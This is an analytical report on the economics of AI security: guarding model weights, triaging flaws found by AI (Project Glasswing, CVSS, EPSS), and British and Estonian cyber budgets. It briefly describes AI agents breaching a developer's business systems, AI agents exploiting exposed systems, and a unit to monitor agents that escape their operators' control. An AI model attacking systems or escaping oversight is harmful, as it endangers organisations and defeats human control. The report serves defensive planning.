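In their design, the developer trains and runs its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in enclaves within that network, each inside a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. The limit is meant to prevent theft even if other defences fail. An intruder could copy two terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second, copying them would take more than 18 days, which gives the developer time to notice.

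The same limit slows legitimate work. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with.

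In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on the RAND report, writes that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes that the US government own them and begin with small pilots that run models but don't train them. The task force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but a forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, suggests that research and development could take five years. The post puts most developers at SL2 or SL3.

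### What developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its "ASL-3" protections for models that could significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 is different from RAND's SL3. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard.

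For models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to SL4 across the industry. It doesn't commit to reaching that level alone, but it plans ambitious research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers and had launched them by April 2026. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

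OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, ties safeguards to a model's abilities. OpenAI won't release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that High capability triggers security controls but that OpenAI had still not specified the response to Critical capability. Nevo criticises the framework for committing to no concrete security measures. OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on security. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

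In version 2.0 of its safety framework, from 2025, Google DeepMind referred directly to RAND's scale and planned SL2 security for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Nevo objects that this would leave such models vulnerable to crime syndicates and insiders.

### Is the next level worth its cost?

To decide whether to move up a level, a developer can add up the expected loss from each class of attacker and estimate how much the higher level would lower the total. The next table uses invented figures. It leaves out amateurs because SL2 already stops them.

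| Attackers | Harm if they steal the weights | Yearly chance at SL2 | At SL3 | At SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic professionals | $0.5bn | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Crime groups and insiders | $1bn | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| States, standard operations | $2bn | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| States, top-priority operations | $5bn | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| **Total expected loss** | | **$405m** | **$320m** | **$145m** |

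SL3 saves $85m a year, and SL4 saves another $175m. The total slightly overstates the loss, because a second theft of the same model usually adds less harm than the first.

Stronger security slows research as well as costing money. Suppose a year of research is worth $2bn to the developer. If SL3 costs $20m and slows research by 1%, its full cost is $40m, so it is worth buying. If moving from SL3 to SL4 costs a further $80m and slows research by another 5%, the full cost of the move is $180m, slightly more than it saves. If the further slowdown were only 3%, the move would cost $140m and be worth buying. A developer in this position might do best to spend first on tools that let researchers use a model without being able to copy it.

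Such delays already happen. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause concerned safeguards in general, not only the protection of weights, but a decision about how strongly to guard weights should take similar delays into account.

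The answer also depends on which experts are right. If no defence can hinder a top-priority state operation, the chance in that row stays at 3% and SL4 saves only $125m. SL4 would then cost more than it saves at a 5% slowdown and, by a smaller margin, at a 3% slowdown.

A developer that bears only a fifth of the harm would gain $17m from moving to SL3, which costs $40m, so it would stay at SL2. Nevo gives this as one reason for government involvement. Another is competition, since a company that slows its research to improve security may fall behind rivals that don't. The company's security spending also achieves less if a thief can steal an equally capable model from a rival.

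### Paying before the need is certain

Some protections take so long to build that a developer must decide whether to start before it knows if it will need them. Suppose a protection costs $20m and takes three years to build, and there is a 40% chance that in three years the developer will need it to avert a $100m loss. Starting now saves an expected $40m, or $20m after the cost. Waiting until the need is certain saves nothing, because the protection would arrive three years too late. In this example, starting now is worthwhile as long as the chance of needing the protection is above 20%.

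A two-stage plan may be cheaper if only part of the work is slow. Suppose the developer can spend $8m now on the building and hardware, then finish the job within six months for another $12m if the need becomes clear. With six months' warning, the expected cost falls to $12.8m and the net saving rises to $27.2m. Without that warning, the first $8m achieves nothing. The two-stage plan is better than building everything now only if the developer would get the warning in at least 80% of the cases where it needs the protection.

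The SL5 Task Force favours this kind of preparation. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, and its first draft concentrates on work that takes years. New security features in AI chips, for example, take that long because a developer has to influence the chipmaker before the design is final. A company can often cut the number of people with access to weights fairly quickly. RAND generally advises finishing one level before paying for the next, but makes an exception for slow measures if a company may need to move up several levels within a few years.

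### Two incidents in October 2026

An incident at Anthropic shows why a developer can't spend its whole security budget on protecting weights. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how researchers at the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) lists meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages among the data they reached. Anthropic said that the researchers did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access that day.

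This is consistent with good separation between the weights and ordinary business systems, but it tests that separation only if the agents tried to cross it. The incident shows that outside software can be a quick way in. Spending to close that route helps protect the weights if an intruder could use what they find there, such as passwords in messages, to get closer to the weights. Otherwise, the developer should judge the spending by the harm to the business. If such an intrusion happened every two years and cost $4m, the expected loss would be $2m a year, far less than the loss from weight theft in the table, even at SL4.

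Anthropic's same-day response would also help less against a theft of weights. Cutting off an intruder's access limits the damage only if the intruder hasn't finished copying the weights, so fast detection and limits on outgoing data work best together.

The other incident involved an alleged insider. OpenAI found a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices around 30 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged an engineer with installing it, and that officials believe the aim was to record conversations about the company's technology. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded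 not guilty.

Stronger protection for weights would do little to stop a hidden microphone from picking up knowledge of how to build better models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* finds 44 ways to steal this knowledge. Some of it can leak in a short conversation or from a glance at a screen, so limits on outgoing data don't contain it. A thief still needs computing power and data to use it, but a method that halves the computing needed for a $1bn training run is worth up to $500m to a rival.

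Some security spending protects both weights and secrets. Anthropic's security plans from 2024, for example, include searching its premises for surveillance equipment. Better checks on insiders also make both assets harder to steal. A developer that counts only the protection of weights would undervalue these measures.

The two incidents provide little evidence of how often states try to steal weights. RAND warns that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years and that many never become public.

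### If open-weight models are catching up

Guarding a model's weights is pointless once anyone can download them, and it loses much of its value once an equally capable open-weight model exists. Stolen weights give attackers an advantage only for the lead time, which is how long open-weight models take to catch up. Suppose a stolen model would let attackers do $100m more harm each month than the best open-weight model would. The theft would cause $2.4bn of extra harm if the lead time were two years, but $400m if it were four months. If shorter lead times cut every harm in the earlier table to a third, SL4 would save only about $58m a year, much less than it costs.

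Guarding weights can be worthwhile even if open-weight models soon catch up, because the newest models carry the gravest risks and defenders have had the least time to prepare for them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. A few months of unrestricted access to such a model could do more harm than years with an older one. The same security can also protect later models. A secure data centre that takes three years to build can guard every new model the developer trains there. Without such protection, a thief who can break in repeatedly could stay ahead of open-weight models indefinitely.

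Published lead times may also understate how long a stolen model stays valuable, because they usually start when a closed model is released publicly, and a thief could take a model that the developer is still testing or using only internally. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for a developer close to automating AI research, whose models may be worth more inside the company than as products. A state that stole such a model could use it to build a better one, and would keep that advantage after an open-weight model matched the stolen one.

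A developer can save money by giving its newest and unreleased models the strongest protection and relaxing the protection on each model as open-weight models catch up with it. It should compare its models with open-weight ones separately for each dangerous ability, because an old model may have lost its lead in hacking and still be better than any open-weight model at helping someone make a biological weapon.

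## Choosing which software flaws to fix first when AI finds thousands

Someone who steals a model's weights or gets past its classifiers still needs something to attack, often a flaw in software that thousands of organisations run. Repairing that flaw protects all of them. Building tools that find and repair flaws is a form of defensive research, work that makes society harder to attack with AI. It is also the best-documented form, because public records show when a flaw became known, when a repair came out and often whether attackers used the flaw.

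AI now finds flaws much faster than people can repair them. Defenders therefore need triage, which means sorting problems by urgency when they can't deal with all of them.

### A competition with planted flaws

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help, and the organisers planted flaws in the code to score the results. In the August 2025 final, the systems of seven teams together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and supplied repairs for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

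The systems repaired about 80% of the planted flaws they found, and the organisers checked these repairs with automatic tests. Repair takes more work outside a competition, and the $152 doesn't cover it. Someone who knows the software has to judge each repair and publish it, and then every user has to install it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that defenders could use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, before other developers built something similar. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists up to $100m in credits for using the model and $4m in donations to open-source security organisations.

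The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that access later expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In October, Anthropic moved the existing members into a wider scheme of vetted access.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that together support much of the internet and much of Anthropic's own infrastructure. Choosing projects this way is a sensible first filter, but it doesn't show whether anyone has time to repair the flaws the model finds.

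Other developers run similar programmes. Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that CodeMender, its AI agent for repairing code, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. OpenAI started a vetted-access programme for defenders in February 2026 and committed $10m in credits. Google's smaller figure isn't directly comparable with most of Glasswing's, because it counts fixes and they count flaws.

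### Flaws found, confirmed and repaired

The largest number of flaws comes from Glasswing's partners. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the project uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws have been rated high or critical so far. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

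Even if the partners had used all $100m in credits by July, each flaw would have cost about $775 in credits, not counting staff time or repairs. But outsiders can't check the partners' figures, because companies often repair their own software quietly. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part. After Anthropic's first results, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained about the missing details in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*.

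Anthropic keeps a public dashboard that counts reports and repairs of flaws in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the early counts, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
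| Reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, are often volunteers. Between the two dates they released 532 repairs, or about 23 a week. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the reports already open. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong and Anthropic may miss repairs that maintainers don't announce.

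VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 repairs. According to Cornelißen, the 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is therefore the better measure of repair. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its more critical reading.

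VulnCheck has better grounds for doubting Anthropic's reported true-positive rate of 94.2%. That figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms have reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), some November totals were lower than October's because the company had found many duplicates among its own reports.

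Unreliable reports have taken up developers' time at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May, after hours of checking, its lead developer Daniel Stenberg concluded that five "confirmed" findings from Mythos contained one flaw, of low severity. VulnCheck reports that curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low or medium severity to be made in public because it receives so many.

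### Where the bottleneck is now

The bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to the work that follows, starting with checking them. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Anthropic describes human review as the limiting step.

It sent another 3,225 reports without independent review. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a scanner through which projects can now request such reports. This removes the wait for independent review, but maintainers have to check the reports themselves.

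Repair is also slow. In a May update on Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that some maintainers had asked it to slow its reports so they had time to design repairs. Organisations that fix their own code have paid staff and don't need to persuade volunteers, and they do much better. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and business customers used another Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a similar effort inside Anthropic.

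Maintainers may also fix more flaws when they can trust the reports. Cornelißen's own small service checks each finding and attaches evidence before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. However, the service has dealt with only 15 projects, and Cornelißen has an interest in the comparison.

Delaying a repair gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. If defenders can find the same flaw independently, attackers can too. Anthropic normally allows 90 days before it publishes the details of a flaw and, according to EconoTimes, plans to cut this to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers, but if a maintainer misses it, attackers get the details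 of an unrepaired flaw.

### Paying for triage instead of more discovery

When maintainers can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them, finding more can still help if it lets them choose more serious ones to fix. That requires a reliable way to tell which flaws are serious, and AI ratings don't yet provide one. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely.

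Suppose a project has 100 reported flaws. Ten of them carry an expected loss of $1m each, and the other 90 carry $10,000 each. The maintainers have time to fix ten.

| Plan | Expected loss removed |
|---|---|
| Ten repairs chosen at random | $1.09m |
| Ten chosen at random from 92 that an AI labels serious, including the worst ten | $1.18m |
| Twenty repairs chosen at random | $2.18m |
| Ten repairs chosen after accurate review | $10m |

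Doubling the number of repairs doubles the benefit, but accurate review multiplies it by nine. Finding another 100 flaws with the same mix would add no benefit under any of these plans, so a funder in this position should pay for reviewers before more scans.

Glasswing, by contrast, budgets 25 times as much for model credits as for donations to open-source organisations. The comparison is rough because partners can also use the credits for checking and repair, but credits alone don't give unpaid maintainers more time.

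### One flaw and four triage tools

An organisation that uses software, rather than writing it, has to decide which repairs to install first. Four common tools can help, and each answers a different question:

- CVSS scores severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage that would allow.
- EPSS estimates the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days.
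- The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws that attackers have already used.
- SSVC is a decision tree that leads from a few questions to a recommended speed of response.

Claude found a flaw in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, that let an attacker without an account read anything in a site's database. The developers repaired it in version 6.19.1, and the public record of the flaw appeared on 20 February 2026. In May attackers were exploiting it to insert malicious scripts into websites, and researchers identified more than 700 affected domains, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026). These sites were still vulnerable because they had not installed the repair, which had been available for three months.

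**CVSS.** CIRCL's *CVE-2026-26980 (GCVE-0-2026-26980)* (2026), a page from Luxembourg's incident response centre, shows two severity scores for this flaw. GitHub, which published the record, scored it 9.4, while NIST's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. For a flaw of this type the formula is

score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + E

rounded up to one decimal place. C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, with 0.56 for high damage, 0.22 for low and 0 for none. E measures ease of exploitation, and both organisations put it at 3.89, the maximum for an attack over a network.

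GitHub assumed high damage to confidentiality and integrity and low damage to availability, which gives a score of 9.4 (5.45 + 3.89, rounded up). NIST assumed that attackers could only read data, which gives 7.5 (3.60 + 3.89, rounded up). The attackers in May also changed websites, which fits GitHub's assumption better. Neither score includes an estimate of how likely an attack was.

On 16 November, EPSS estimated a 71% probability that CVE-2026-26980 would be exploited. An earlier reading on CVELogic's *CVE-2026-26980* (2026) was 16.5%, which was already higher than the scores of about 97% of other flaws. EPSS estimates the chance of exploitation anywhere, so an organisation's own risk also depends on whether attackers can reach its copy of the software.

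US civilian agencies must fix the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities by a deadline. The Hacker News' *CISA Adds 5 Actively Exploited Artifactory, ScreenConnect, and RouterOS Flaws to KEV* (2026) reports five additions that agencies had to fix by 25 September. An entry on the list is strong evidence that a flaw is dangerous, but a flaw's absence is only weak evidence that it is safe. The Ghost flaw, for example, still wasn't listed on 21 September, almost four months after ThaiCERT's warning.

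CISA's version of the SSVC decision tree is based on four questions: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, whether it would give them partial or total control, and how much the organisation's work and the public's wellbeing depend on the system. On 20 February CISA answered the first three with "none", "yes" and "total". Each organisation has to answer the fourth for itself.

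| Importance of the system | With CISA's February answers | With attacks under way |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Track | Attend |
| Medium | Track | Act |
| High | Attend | Act |

"Track" means installing the fix at the usual time, "attend" means sooner than usual, and "act" means as soon as possible. The tree produces sensible recommendations if someone keeps the answers current. But CIRCL's page still showed "none" for exploitation in November, so an organisation that relied on it would have been too slow. The website vuln.today filled in a different version of the tree automatically and got the result "out-of-cycle", which means installing the fix before the next regular update.

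Ranking by severity alone would have flagged the Ghost flaw in February, but it also flags too many others. In late September, according to The Hacker News, VulnCheck's list of 300 flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing included 180 rated high or critical, and attackers had exploited two, one of them the Ghost flaw. An organisation running all the affected software would have had to make 90 urgent repairs for each exploited flaw. *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the other exploited flaw, in the file server Rejetto HFS, lets an attacker run code without logging in.

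By November VulnCheck had counted 442 such flaws and still knew of only two that had been exploited, which it treats as evidence that the danger is exaggerated. The low number of exploited flaws suggests that most individual repairs prevent little loss. But it doesn't show what attackers would have done if they had found the flaws first, and it leaves out thousands of findings that aren't public yet.

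The tools work best as inputs to an estimate of expected loss. Suppose a hospital finds a flaw with a severity of 9.8 on a test server, where it estimates a 1% chance of an attack and a loss of $50,000 if one happens. Another flaw, with a severity of 7.5, is in the booking system, where it estimates a 30% chance and a loss of $400,000. If the first repair takes five hours and the second takes ten, the first prevents $100 of expected loss per hour of work and the second prevents $12,000. The hospital should therefore fix the booking system first, even though its flaw has the lower severity score.

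### What NIST analyses first

Many organisations get severity scores and lists of affected products from NIST's National Vulnerability Database. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new records in the public catalogue of flaws by early November 2026, or about 300 a day. In April NIST stopped trying to analyse all of them promptly. It now prioritises flaws that are on CISA's known-exploited list, in software the federal government uses, or in software that meets an official US definition of "critical".

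This is a form of triage that rations analysts' time. It suits federal agencies better than small companies whose main software falls outside all three groups. It also carries over any gaps in CISA's list. The Ghost flaw appeared before the change, but a similar one today could wait for analysis while attackers were using it.

In August NIST asked the public 30 questions about how to adapt the database to AI, with answers due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). NIST considers periodic scans, fixed priorities and manual repair increasingly inadequate, and wants a system that is "continuous, contextual, and automated". Such a system might have updated the Ghost record when the attacks began. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Poireault that he would use AI to find flaws but wouldn't yet trust it to repair critical systems.

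### Why attackers can use AI more freely

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives a more general reason for the gap between finding flaws and fixing them in *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, a report for the news site The Record, argues that an attacker's AI can keep trying by itself because it gets a clear signal of success: an exploit either works or doesn't. Defenders often have no such signal. They also work on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, lists typical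 obstacles that an AI product does not remove, such as getting money to replace an old server or finding a time when the company can tolerate an interruption.

The Glasswing figures fit this argument well. AI has greatly sped up defenders' search for flaws, a task with a clear signal because a test can show that a program crashes. Progress slows at the stages that need someone's judgement or permission.

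The risk that a repair will cause an outage can justify testing it first. Suppose that installing a repair immediately has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $500,000, and that a week of testing lowers the chance to 0.5%. Testing therefore saves $7,500 on average. If a break-in would cost $1m, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.75%. An organisation that faces a weekly chance of 0.2% should test first. If AI lets attackers move faster and the chance rises to 2%, it should install the repair immediately.

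The organisation can change this trade-off by buying a system that quickly reverses a bad repair. If an outage then costs only $50,000, a week of testing saves just $750, and immediate installation makes sense even at a weekly risk of 0.2%. Chismon's argument is therefore a reason to spend on backups, test systems and quick reversal, and to be sceptical of products sold as fully automatic defence. The NCSC suggests judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and starting with low-risk uses such as summarising reports on threats. It is also working on automated defence through the national programme Cyber Shield.

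Chismon gives no estimate of how much loss defensive spending prevents. Stronger attackers can make an extra dollar of defence worth either more or less, as in the Gordon–Loeb model.

### Record patching and the missing wave of attacks

Martin also reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned about advanced AI, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This could mean that the patches were working, that attackers had been slow to adopt AI, that victims hadn't yet noticed break-ins, or that most attackers used stolen passwords and so didn't need software flaws. The number of patches released also doesn't show how many organisations installed them.

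In November, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described attacks by AI agents that searched organisations' internet-facing systems and tried to exploit them in quick succession. Some services went down, and attackers gained a foothold in some systems for further activity, according to the NCSC account quoted in Whitehouse's *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026). None of the weaknesses was new, and the agents used common tools. But the attacks were faster and more persistent than before, and they cost less because attackers could use cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

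These incidents suggest that installing existing patches and closing off exposed systems may now prevent more loss per dollar than searching for unknown flaws. They don't show how much loss this would prevent, because the NCSC describes attacks that succeeded and can't count those that earlier patches stopped.

A trial could measure the saving directly. A government might pick 1,000 hospitals at random and spend $3m helping them install software fixes faster, then compare them with 1,000 similar hospitals that got no help. If the first group had 20 break-ins and the second 30, at $500,000 each, the programme would appear to have saved $5m. But a difference of ten could easily arise by chance, so the trial would need more hospitals or several years to show whether the money was well spent.

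## National budgets: Britain's Cyber Shield and Estonia's minimum viable state

A government has to choose among thousands of organisations, most of which it doesn't run, whereas a hospital chooses among its own software flaws. The government can pay to find weaknesses in as many organisations as possible, or it can pick a few essential services and make sure they keep running even after a successful attack. Britain's October 2026 Budget puts most of its new cybersecurity money into finding weaknesses and automating defence. An Estonian white paper from June 2026 instead starts with a short list of essential services.

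### What Britain announced

Four days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out a package of more than £600m, including the £130m for AI cyber defence. Stan (2026) gives further details of the non-security spending in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*.

| Purpose | Announced sum |
|---|---|
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m |
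| National Cyber Shield | £60m |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m |
| AI Security Institute | £120m |
| Investment in British AI companies | £60m |
| Buying research and development from AI companies | £60m |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m over three years |
| Chip design academy | £18m |
| Research on AI and jobs | £10m a year |

On Budget day the government added £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will monitor AI agents that escape their operators' control, and £24m for cybersecurity in public services such as hospitals and schools. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the total at more than £700m. In April the UK Government (2026) had separately promised £90m over three years for cyber resilience, including at smaller firms, through existing schemes. These figures are all announced funding, not recorded spending.

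The NERV Centre will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Muncaster (2026), in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, describes the more ambitious Cyber Shield as a network of "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against attacks. Each organisation would control its own agents, which would warn one another about intruders. The system would also scan critical internet addresses and automatically block malicious websites nationwide. The NCSC plans to test it with government departments and infrastructure operators first, and admits that the project faces "significant delivery challenges".

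Cyber Shield's £60m includes a £25m challenge fund for British AI and security companies. The government will also explore a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where organisations could test defensive agents. Stan notes that the Treasury didn't say when the tools would come into use or how far they would act without human oversight.

### A two-year warning and a five-year plan

In *Cyber chief*, published in November, the NCSC warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It mainly argued that "tech on the cheap" has left organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit. The attacks it described the same month, in which AI agents exploited familiar flaws, support the point about old weaknesses, but they don't establish the two-year date, which is a judgement about how quickly attackers will improve.

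If the date is right, Cyber Shield may come too late. According to IT Pro's *UK wants an AI-powered anti-hacking system*, GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, said in May that it hoped to have the system running within five years. For much of that time, organisations would have to rely on repairing their own systems.

Many may not be ready to do so. Galbraith (2026) argues in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the two programmes depend on execution as well as technology. The National Audit Office (NAO), Britain's public spending watchdog, supports this concern in *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. It reports that independent assessments of 58 critical government systems in 2024 found significant gaps in resilience. The government didn't know how vulnerable at least 228 older systems were, and one in three of its cybersecurity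 posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff. These figures are about two years old. A new NCSC centre in Manchester will train government specialists, but it can't fill those posts immediately.

More scanning will add to the repair work. The AI minister told the BBC in October that AI tools had already found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. In April, the security minister said AI was finding vulnerabilities in critical systems faster than any human team could patch them (UK Government, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026). NERV could at least show the government where the 228 older systems are weakest, but someone would still have to repair or replace them.

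Kelly (2026), in *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*, also reports that MPs warned in a survey that the country was unprepared, and that a House of Lords committee had earlier criticised the government's preparations. These opinions are weaker evidence than the audit, but they suggest that the new money hasn't ended doubts about the country's readiness.

### Estonia's test for what must not fail

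Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, argue that a state that protects everything to the same standard protects nothing well. The ten authors include senior Estonian officials, security specialists from two banks, and two employees of Nortal, a technology company with a public-sector business. Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs offers the paper as a contribution to debate, so it is neither a law nor a budget.

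Its central idea is the "minimum viable state", the set of functions a country can't do without even for an hour. A function qualifies only if losing it would, within minutes or hours, directly threaten life, constitutional continuity, public order, the state's authority, financial settlement or national trust. It must also be unable to run acceptably at reduced quality. Political importance alone doesn't qualify a function. The other functions fall into two lower tiers.

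| Tier | Examples | Tolerable interruption | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable state | National identity, emergency lines, control of power and water, core payment systems | Minutes | Continuous independent audits, rehearsed fallback |
| Regulated essential services | Taxes and benefits, ports, most of the health system | Hours to days | Audits required by law, published recovery targets |
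| Wider economy | Small firms, councils' back offices, consumer services | Best effort, within limits | Basic security, enforced through procurement, insurance and consumer law |

Raieste and colleagues want the law to define the top tier and cap its size. For each function in it, the government would keep a register of what the function depends on, who supplies each part, where the supplier is based and what the country would use instead. The government would also choose whether to run the function itself, regulate a domestic supplier, share a supplier with allies under a treaty, or buy the function commercially with rights to audit the supplier and leave the contract.

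The cap may be hard to keep. The paper calls the top tier a "handful" of functions, but its examples already include court and property registers, key telecoms systems and hospitals. Each has its own suppliers, and protecting a function achieves little if a supplier it can't do without is left out.

### Following digital identity through its dependencies

Digital identity, for example, belongs in the top tier. If it failed, officials, doctors and bank customers might be unable to prove who they were online. Someone selling a house can wait a few days or show a passport in person, but a payment system can't check thousands of customers that way.

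It also belongs to what Raieste and colleagues call the "national trust backbone", the shared services that other functions rely on to tell whether a person, record or instruction is genuine. The backbone has six layers: identity, signatures, official registers, secure data exchange, audit logs and protected hosting. A service can be public or private, as long as it meets the same top standard. A government can find these services by tracing each top-tier function back to the systems it relies on for trust and looking for those that appear repeatedly.

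A bank transfer, for example, may need an identity service to establish who is paying and a signature to show that the customer approved the payment. If identity fails, customers may be unable to pay even though the settlement system between the banks still works. A register entry for identity might look like this, following the paper's principles:

| Identity depends on | Possible failure | Fallback |
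|---|---|---|
| Chips in identity cards | Flaw in the chip's cryptography | Another means of identification, built on different technology |
| Population register | Deleted or false entries | Signed records and a second copy abroad |
| Data exchange | Outage of the shared channel | A rehearsed alternative route |
| Hosting | Supplier fails or withdraws | A second cloud |

The first of these failures happened in 2017, when a chip flaw led Estonia to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards as a precaution. Raieste and colleagues say the country kept functioning because people had other ways to prove their identity.

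Alternatives help less if they share a dependency. Suppose a country has two means of identification, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that both fail is 0.01%. But if both also rely on a population register with a 0.5% chance of failing, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.51%. A third means of identification would barely change that figure, whereas halving the register's risk would lower it to about 0.26%, so the next pound should go to the register.

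The paper recommends that no single compromise be able to disable more than one layer of the backbone, and that fallbacks carry ordinary traffic, because a fallback nobody has used may not work. However, its targets for switching between parts of the backbone are measured in days, while the top tier can tolerate only minutes of interruption. Such slow switching is workable only if most people already have a second means of identification when the first fails.

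### Why the authors reject matching attackers' spending

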